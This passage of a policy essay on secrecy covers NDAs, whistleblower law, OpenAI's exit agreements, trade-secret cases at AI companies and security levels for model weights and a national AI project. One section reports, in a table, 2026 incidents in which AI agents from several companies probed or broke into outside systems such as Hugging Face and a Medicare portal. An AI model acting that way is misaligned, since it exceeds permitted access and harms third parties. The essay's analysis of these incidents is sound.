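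Their main estimate was a drop of 0.27 stars for an industry in which every worker had an NDA. In the average industry, about 60 percent of workers had one, so the average drop was about 0.16 stars, or 4.7 percent of the mean rating of 3.48. The part of the review listing a job's drawbacks grew by 8 percent, while the part listing its advantages did not grow. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 percent, and reviewers became 20 percent less likely to hide details such as their job title. The final version, published in 2026, found slightly larger effects. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives a 6 percent fall in ratings and a 24 percent rise in mentions of harassment.

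These people had kept quiet even though Glassdoor let them post anonymously. Employers had sued the site more than 100 times to identify reviewers, and most of the suits had failed. A small risk of getting caught, or the belief that they had promised not to speak, was evidently enough to silence some of them. This suggests that a contract can deter people the employer would struggle to identify, at least when they would gain only the satisfaction of warning others.

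The study is limited as evidence about strategic secrets because it measures complaints about employers, and Glassdoor tells reviewers not to post trade secrets. Its NDA figures also cover industries, not individual reviewers. The study attributes 20 to 30 percent of the effect to news coverage of NDAs, so some people may have spoken because the subject was in the news.

Later studies of similar laws suggest similar effects. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that the business press covered affected companies more, especially their legal problems, and more negatively. The change was largest for companies with many employees and high media visibility. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that workplace safety improved and companies filled vacancies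 faster. The reforms may also have had drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, a study of more than 50,000 American start-ups, links them to an 8 percent fall in the hiring of women, which it attributes to companies' fear of legal risk.

### Rules that weaken a sense of obligation

A contract can also affect how employees feel about keeping a secret. Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, interviewed 111 employees of two high-technology companies about access restrictions, which control who can obtain a secret, and handling procedures, which set out how people who have it should treat it.

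Employees who were more familiar with handling procedures felt more obliged to protect secrets, while those more familiar with access restrictions felt less obliged. Both relationships varied with how strictly employees thought the company enforced its rules. *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret*, Hannah's version of the research for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes one company as a start-up of about 125 people and the other as a corporation with more than 70,000. The mistakes it warns against include showing employees that the company does not trust them and punishing them when it could have helped them.

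Restricting access helps employers in court, but if Hannah is right, it may also weaken the loyalty of the employees it shuts out. The finding also supports Simmel's worry about isolated holders. But it comes from one round of interviews at two companies, and it concerns reported feelings rather than behavior. Employees who already felt little attachment may have paid more attention to the restrictions.

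### What an employer may not forbid

Congress limited the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 so that companies could not use it to hide crimes. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees, or refer to a policy that explains it. If an employer sues an employee who was not given this notice, it cannot collect legal fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) under the Act.

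Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has forbidden anyone to hinder a person from reporting possible securities violations to it, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Under this rule, known as Rule 21F-17, the SEC does not need to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with clients. The SEC has also applied the rule to privately held companies.

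California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, added whistleblower protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of every danger.

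A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The bill would cover employees and contractors throughout the AI industry, and no employment contract could waive its protections. It would protect reports of dangerous or illegal conduct and of security weaknesses that might let a foreign party steal AI technology.

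These rules create official channels, but none gives an employee a general right to take technical secrets to a newspaper. Someone who goes to the press because they distrust those channels or think the public should know still risks a lawsuit. The rules may help protect secrets by giving worried employees another place to take their concerns, although nobody has shown that they reduce leaks.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

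In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed how OpenAI had been trying to keep former employees quiet. According to her report, quoted in Willison (2024), departing staff received an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the share in the company they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars.

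Companies often offer severance pay in return for a promise of silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this "egregious and unusual". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement, although he risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

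The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized the day after the first story. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that he had not known about the provision. A few days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that they carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 2023, of the company that handled the equity. They gave it wide power to take equity back, though the signatures do not prove that he had read every clause. A termination letter, quoted in a repost of the Vox story by mhlakhani (2024), gave staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units.

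OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the company had told everyone, and pointed out that people still bound could not say so. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged reports to regulators.

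The agreements probably discouraged criticism for a while, since few former employees criticized OpenAI publicly before May 2024. But they did little to protect its technology, because staff already had separate duties to keep technical information confidential, and those duties continued after the company dropped the non-disparagement terms. The lifelong ban on disparagement protected the company's reputation, and the ban itself became what Goffman would call a dark secret, because it contradicted the company's image as devoted to the public good.

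The threat failed with Kokotajlo, who had already decided to give up money to remain free to speak. It may have worked on people who cared more about the money, but their number is unknown. It could not have deterred earlier leaks by employees who learned of it only as they left. The case does not prove that harsh terms make people disloyal, because some of the critics had lost faith in the company's leaders for other reasons. But once the terms became known, they gave current staff a new reason for distrust, and OpenAI had to drop the terms within about a week.

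### Whom the law can reach

Trade-secret law is most likely to deter a competitor that does business where the secret's owner can sue. Such a company may have to hand over its emails, stop selling a product and pay damages, so its lawyers have reason to warn new employees against bringing files with them. Foreign companies that sell in the United States also face this risk. Engineers who left Motorola in Malaysia took thousands of documents to Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera sold its radios in the United States, and in 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million, which the courts later reduced.

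A foreign intelligence officer who stays at home does not have to worry about going to prison for stealing trade secrets. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who sought General Electric's jet engine technology, was sentenced to 20 years in 2022, but only because he had travelled to Belgium to meet a source and the Belgians extradited him to the United States. Prosecutors can more easily reach an employee who helps such an officer, but that employee may still expect to go undetected, as the FBI agent Robert Hanssen did, or plan to leave the country first. A government can also use a stolen method without selling a product that the owner could examine for signs of the theft.

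Ideas that employees remember are hard to protect, even between companies in the same city. Memorizing a trade secret does not make it lawful to use, but it may leave no download for an investigator to find. The 2016 Act also forbids courts from restricting someone's new job merely because of what they know. Many people do not see such knowledge as belonging to their former employer. In a later analysis of his 111 interviews, Hannah (2007) concluded that people who change jobs decide whether something is a secret partly by whether they consider it part of their own knowledge.

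Knowledge of what does not work is especially hard to police. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months by advising against them, much as the atomic spies helped Soviet scientists avoid American dead ends. Lawyers call such knowledge a negative trade secret. Almeling and colleagues found only two cases involving negative trade secrets in their sample from 1950 to 2007 and none in 2008, though they noticed that courts sometimes dealt with such claims without using the term.

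## What has leaked from frontier AI companies and what has stayed secret

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the leading American developers of advanced AI, constantly hire one another's researchers, who take what they remember with them. Since 2023 these frontier companies have lost source code, designs for AI supercomputers, draft announcements and revenue figures. Nobody has publicly shown that a thief copied the weights of their current closed models (those whose weights they don't publish). But the public record includes only losses that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it is better evidence about accidents and clumsy thefts than about skilled espionage.

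### Model weights

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had received them with the owner's permission. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

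Posting weights online reveals the leak immediately, so the lack of such postings is good evidence that no careless or idealistic employee has released a leading closed model. It is weak evidence that spies have not copied one, because they would not announce it.

Weights should be easier to guard than methods. Most employees can use a model without access to the file that holds its weights, and that file is so large that a company can slow any attempt to copy it by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. A rival can still reproduce some of a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. Companies that sell access to a model cannot hide its answers, so secrecy gives them little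 protection against distillation.

### Methods and training details

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work and took details of how the company designed its technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries the *New York Times* story, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023. According to Fortune (2024), they did not inform the FBI, and nobody thought the hacker worked for a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 because two people described it to the *Times*.

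OpenAI's staff kept the intrusion out of the press for about 15 months. That is unsurprising, because if 500 people knew, they would have had about an 86 percent chance of keeping it quiet that long even at Grimes's high estimate of how often people talk. The intrusion led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, to warn the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 but said the memo was not the reason.

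OpenAI was better at keeping GPT-4 secret. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tested it. OpenAI left the model's size, training method and data out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a detailed description of GPT-4's design, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Companies now publish long reports on what their closed models can do and how they behave in safety tests, but leave out most of what a competitor would need to reproduce the models. Google DeepMind used to publish much of its research quickly, but the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the lab had begun to hold back papers on generative AI that might help competitors.

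Some of this secrecy now conflicts with the law. California requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block the requirement. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had relied on generalizations and hypotheticals (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Appeal judges also seemed sceptical in November (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). If xAI loses, its competitors will learn roughly what data it uses, but not how it trains its models.

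### Files that employees took

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. They put the number at about 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The files could have helped a competitor build the machines that train models, but they did not include a model.

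Meanwhile, Ding was involved with two Chinese start-ups without telling Google. Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan boasted of experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though Ding was at the office.

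The Next Web credits Google with detecting the theft, which happened about 19 months after the first upload. According to the indictment, Google searched his network records after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Like Thomas Cavanagh at Northrop, he gave himself away while trying to profit from what he had taken. A spy who had avoided investors might have kept the files unnoticed.

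In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023, months after the uploads.

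In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort". The theft counts had carried up to ten years each, so the maximum penalty was a poor guide to the actual sentence. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he was appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him.

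Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, is accused of taking material closer to the model itself. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the company accuses him of taking its "entire code base". According to his court filings, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. In September 2025 a judge barred him from working at OpenAI, which had offered him a job, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew the offer.

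xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI accused one of them, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to his own device. OpenAI replied that he had deleted the material before he joined, and that Li had never worked there.

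Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, she wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of former employees but had not stated a plausible one against OpenAI. In June she dismissed the case for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI failed to show that Li revealed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin also held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her reasoning makes it hard for a company to sue over a secret that a recruit simply mentions in conversation.

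| Case | Allegation | Court's findings | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Ding | Stole Google's AI infrastructure secrets to benefit himself, Chinese companies and the Chinese state | Guilty of theft; not enough evidence that he meant to help the state | Sentenced September 2026; appealing |
| xAI v. Li | Copied xAI's whole code base to personal accounts | Early restraining order; no final finding known | Civil suit, with a criminal investigation reported in 2025 |
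| xAI v. OpenAI | Recruited xAI's staff to obtain its secrets | No plausible claim against OpenAI | Dismissed June 2026; xAI is appealing |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Took hardware secrets through former Apple staff | None yet | Filed July 2026 |

MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI filed its opening appeal brief in August, arguing that Lin had made trade secret cases almost impossible to bring. OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Apple has also sued OpenAI, over consumer devices rather than AI models. It alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple employee, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. OpenAI says it has no interest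 in other companies' trade secrets.

If xAI's case had gone further, xAI would still have had to show that OpenAI used what the employees took. Beck Reed Riden contrasts this with a dispute over self-driving cars, in which the founder of a new company had allegedly copied his former employer's code. An expert testified that ten weeks was too short for the new company to develop the abilities it demonstrated without that code. AI companies release improved models so often that a sudden advance proves much less. A stolen training method may also leave no trace that an outsider can find in the finished model.

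### Accidental exposures and unnamed sources

Anthropic revealed two secrets by mistake within a week in March 2026. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to the public. One of them, a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, described unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Another Fortune (2026) article reported that Anthropic's website management system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private.

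Accounts differ on who found the Mythos files. Quartz credits the Fortune reporter Bea Nolan, who asked two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, to assess the files separately. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a personal blog post, says Fortune got the draft from the researchers. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed the data store and blamed human error. Anthropic had already written the announcement, so it lost control over the timing more than it lost a lasting secret.

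Five days later Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included internal source code. According to Fortune (2026), the release exposed about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic said an employee had made a packaging mistake and no customer data had leaked. Competitors could study how the assistant worked, but they did not get the weights of the model behind it.

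Both exposures were mistakes, and both came from systems that Anthropic used to publish material. A review by a second person, or a system that keeps files private by default, would have been more useful than compartments, which would not have helped much in publishing systems. Loyalty and the threat of prison do not prevent mistakes like these.

Other secrets came out through people who spoke to reporters. *The Wall Street Journal* learned from unnamed sources in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters cited an unnamed source for Anthropic's revenue in August, and Axios cited one for OpenAI's in September. Some of these sources may have had permission to talk, as in the planted stories that Pozen describes. Revenue also won't stay secret for long at either company, since both have filed to sell shares to the public and will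 have to publish accounts.

### How long the public waited to hear about agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, probed or broke into the systems of several outside organizations. These systems included those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

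| Incident | Date | Public knowledge | Interval | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3 days after the attack ended | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents probe the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 25 September | About 14 weeks | OpenAI, after telling the government on 10 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations during tests | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
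| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | About 19 September | About 4 months | Journalists; Google then confirmed it |

In the case that became public fastest, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI concluded, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The other three cases took about three months or more to become public.

These intervals include both the time a company took to notice an incident and the time it then stayed silent, so they do not prove deliberate delay. The table also omits undisclosed incidents, and as with the spies in Herbig's records, the longest-hidden cases are the most likely to be missing. The true average wait is therefore probably longer than the table suggests, unless companies have kept very few incidents secret.

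### The companies as secret-keepers

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand by 2025. Google DeepMind also employs thousands. Most of them could not explain how to train a leading model, but the companies do not publish how many could. Even a few hundred would be a large group to keep a secret that one person can explain to another in a conversation.

OpenAI has tried to reduce that number. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that it had put some projects inside "tents", a form of compartmentation. While it was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers.

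In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and a rule that two people had to authorize access. But Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders, a category that would have included an employee like Fuchs, from the threats these controls had to stop.

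xAI told the court that it let only a small group of engineers and executives see its model's code, watched for unusual downloads and made departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted everything. It alleges that Li signed such a certificate and broke it almost at once. If that is true, its precautions gave it evidence for a lawsuit but did not keep the code inside the company.

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them that download monitoring cannot detect. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired a group of OpenAI's researchers in 2025. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated that year that about a third of OpenAI's hires left within two years, compared with a fifth at Anthropic. Apple said in its complaint that more than 400 of its former employees were at OpenAI. California bans non-compete clauses, so employees there can go straight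 to a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind was paying some staff not to work for a competitor for up to a year, Business Insider reported in 2025. Even the exit agreements that OpenAI has abandoned did not stop people from taking jobs elsewhere.

Contractors and customers add to the number of people who can leak information. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplied training data to several competing companies, had left thousands of pages about its clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. According to Quartz, a small group of customers already had access to Mythos when its name leaked. Someone who only uses a model learns what it can do, but a contractor who prepares training data may also learn something about how the developer trained it.

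### How quickly rivals matched each other

If methods leak easily, competitors should catch up quickly. GPT-4 had a clear lead when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it took about a year for Anthropic to claim that Claude 3 Opus had surpassed it on standard tests. OpenAI's next large advance was o1, released in September 2024, which reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. Just over four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and described publicly how it had trained the model.

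These intervals are weak evidence that secrets leaked, because competitors can also discover methods independently. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Hiring is an unlikely explanation, since more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked only in China, according to a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Both claims could be true, because a company could work out a method itself and still use a competitor's answers to save time.

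The release of o1 must itself have helped DeepSeek, because it showed every competitor that long reasoning worked and was worth the cost. Researchers at different companies also read the same papers and buy similar chips, so several may be close to the same discovery at once. DeepSeek could therefore have succeeded without a leak from OpenAI's tents, and its success shows that keeping a method inside one would not have preserved OpenAI's lead for long.

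## How the factors apply to AI companies and to a national AI project

An AI company has to protect its training methods, its models' weights and, before a release, the existence of new capabilities. To steal a leading model's weights, a thief has to copy terabytes of data. An algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method that makes training or running a model better or cheaper, may be simple enough to explain in a conversation. Anyone who has tried a new model can tell others what it does.

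Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen method may be useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rival with enough computers and skilled staff can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were 16 months out of date would need about four times as much computing power for the same result.

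*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after OpenAI fired him, argues that methods already needed protection because companies were developing the ones behind much more powerful models. Losing GPT-4's weights, by contrast, would hardly matter in a few years. He is right about any method that is still valuable when those models arrive, but many will not be. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee, cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. With a lag that short, most methods probably need protection for a year or two at most.

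The number of people with access to each secret also differs. In an invented example, 20 people at a company can copy the weights, 500 understand its best methods and 5,000 know what its unreleased model can do. For these numbers, the table uses Grimes's two estimates of how often people reveal secrets, and then the rate of known spying at wartime Los Alamos.

| Secret | Holders | Exposure within two years, low estimate | Exposure within two years, high estimate | At least one spy within two years, Los Alamos rate |
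|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20 | under 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Methods | 500 | 0.4% | 22% | 49% |
| Capability | 5,000 | 4% | 91% | almost certain |

Los Alamos was an extreme case, so the last column shows what a determined rival might achieve rather than what is likely. Even so, a company can reasonably hope to protect its weights from its own staff, but it has much less reason to hope it can protect its methods from them. The table leaves out hackers, who are probably a greater danger to weights than staff are.

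### RAND's five security levels

The best-known plan for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Lead author Sella Nevo and his colleagues interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Some of the protections added |
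|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
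| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3's protections would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

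*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is less favourable and describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. Outsiders cannot check either assessment because the companies keep the details of their defences secret. Both papers say a capable state could probably get past those defences.

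### Size and compartments

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical. Much of the disagreement disappears if staff can use the model through software that never lets them read the whole weights file. A company with thousands of employees could then have only a few dozen who can copy the weights, so the size of its workforce would matter little for this kind of secret.

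Methods are harder to divide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five parallel levels for them, with progressively stricter compartments. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments with code names and access lists. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system enforce the boundaries, even against administrators. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They concede that this is especially difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas, a problem Szilard also complained about in the Manhattan Project.

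*Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects security strong enough to stop a state to slow research a great deal, including research on safety. Nobody has measured by how much, but a modest delay could shrink the leader's advantage as much as a theft would. If strict compartments made two years of research take two and a half, the leader would lose six months of the seven-month gap that Mahmood cites. A company could also fall behind domestic competitors that accept fewer restrictions. A government could remove that risk by merging the companies' work or imposing the same rules on all of them, but foreign rivals would still gain from the delay.

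### Culture and sanctions

AI researchers come from a field that long published its best ideas, and many have friends at competing companies. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about recruited spies and employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at conferences. Aschenbrenner complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups". The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a consultancy that investigated the companies for the US government, had heard of staff running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Companies have since tightened their controls.

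A national project could change how staff behave outside work in ways an ordinary employer cannot. At the fourth of the proposed security levels for methods, staff would report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit their publications for review. At the fifth, they would work only at approved sites and might live there. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, thinks that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo replies that the harshest rules would affect only the small groups who work directly with the weights of the most advanced models. That reply is persuasive for weights, but applying the same rules to methods would affect far more people, because far more people know them.

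A government takeover might also weaken employees' loyalty. Someone who joined a company to build useful products may object to building weapons, and someone who believes software should be open may feel entitled to release it. Like Snowden, such people could disclose secrets without any rival recruiting them.

Government control would allow heavier punishment. If the government classified the work, someone who passed it to a foreign power could face life in prison under the Espionage Act, whereas Linwei Ding received less than a year for stealing Google's files. The difference may matter most to people tempted by money, because a bribe has to compensate them for the risk of punishment. Spies should therefore cost less to recruit in a private company than in a classified project.

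But the chance of getting caught usually matters more, and a company can raise it without the government's help. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the agency began monitoring staff for unusual activity. It also required two people to approve sensitive decisions. These measures would suit an AI company too.

### The rival's appeal and the case of Qian Xuesen

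China can recruit insiders by appealing to patriotism, offering money or putting pressure on relatives, but it has no equivalent of the Communist sympathies that brought Moscow so many volunteers in the 1930s and 1940s. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, expects China to keep using economic espionage and recruiting talent abroad. Recruiting a researcher openly may be more useful than receiving stolen documents from one, because experienced researchers also know which ideas are worth trying, and that judgement is hard to write down.

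By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. A national project that excluded them would lose far more loyal researchers than spies. If 250 of a project's 500 researchers were Chinese-born and one of them was a spy, dismissing them all would remove 249 loyal people. It would also miss spies born elsewhere, and the Manhattan Project spies Hall, Greenglass and Koval were all born in America.

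Qian Xuesen's case shows how exclusion can help a rival. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance on suspicion that he was a Communist, though it never proved that he had spied. It kept him under restrictions for five years before he left for China, where he led the country's missile development. If he was loyal, the government caused the harm it was trying to prevent. A spy could have passed on documents, but Qian brought China decades of expertise and trained other engineers.

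Careful vetting is also slow. A standard government background check can take months or even years, which is long when the lead in the field is about seven months. The project could keep the number of checks manageable by reserving the strictest ones for people who could copy weights or who worked in the most sensitive compartments. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* suggests that the government help companies screen such people, with changes to employment law if necessary, and cites the rules for nuclear facilities as a precedent. Screening by access would still produce false alarms, but it would subject fewer people to them.

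### What a national project would need

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work (The Washington Times, 2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for Gladstone AI, then examined what such a project would have to protect, including data centres, hardware suppliers and its own staff. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) used these findings to argue for military-grade security.

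Secrecy would not protect the project from sabotage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack that might cost $20,000 and shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The attack's details are redacted in the Gladstone report. China could delay repairs because it makes many of the parts needed for them. A rival that could not copy the project's work would have more reason to disrupt the project.

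Nevo proposes that the government make SL5 available before anyone needs it. The government would start with small facilities that run models but do not train them, then build full-size data centres with private partners. He estimates that the large facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that companies will not pay for enough security themselves because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less. The think tank IFP (2025) makes the same argument and proposes "Special Compute Zones" where the government would help.

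AI Frontiers first reported Nevo as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, then clarified that he thinks a project would need it only if stopping another state's top-priority operations was critical. Most supporters of a national project believe that stopping such operations would be critical, so the correction makes little practical difference to their plans.

Estimates of the delay vary. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said it aimed to give American companies the option of SL5 security within three years. The task force has more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that the research and development alone could take five years. On either estimate,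 most of today's methods will have lost their value by then, so the investment makes sense mainly for protecting later models.

A national project would have one clear advantage over a company, because it would not have to sell access to its models. Nevo says nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure outsiders cannot extract its weights. A national project could avoid this problem and make distillation much harder by keeping its best model on an isolated network, while a company that did the same would lose its customers.

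### Critics of the Manhattan Project analogy

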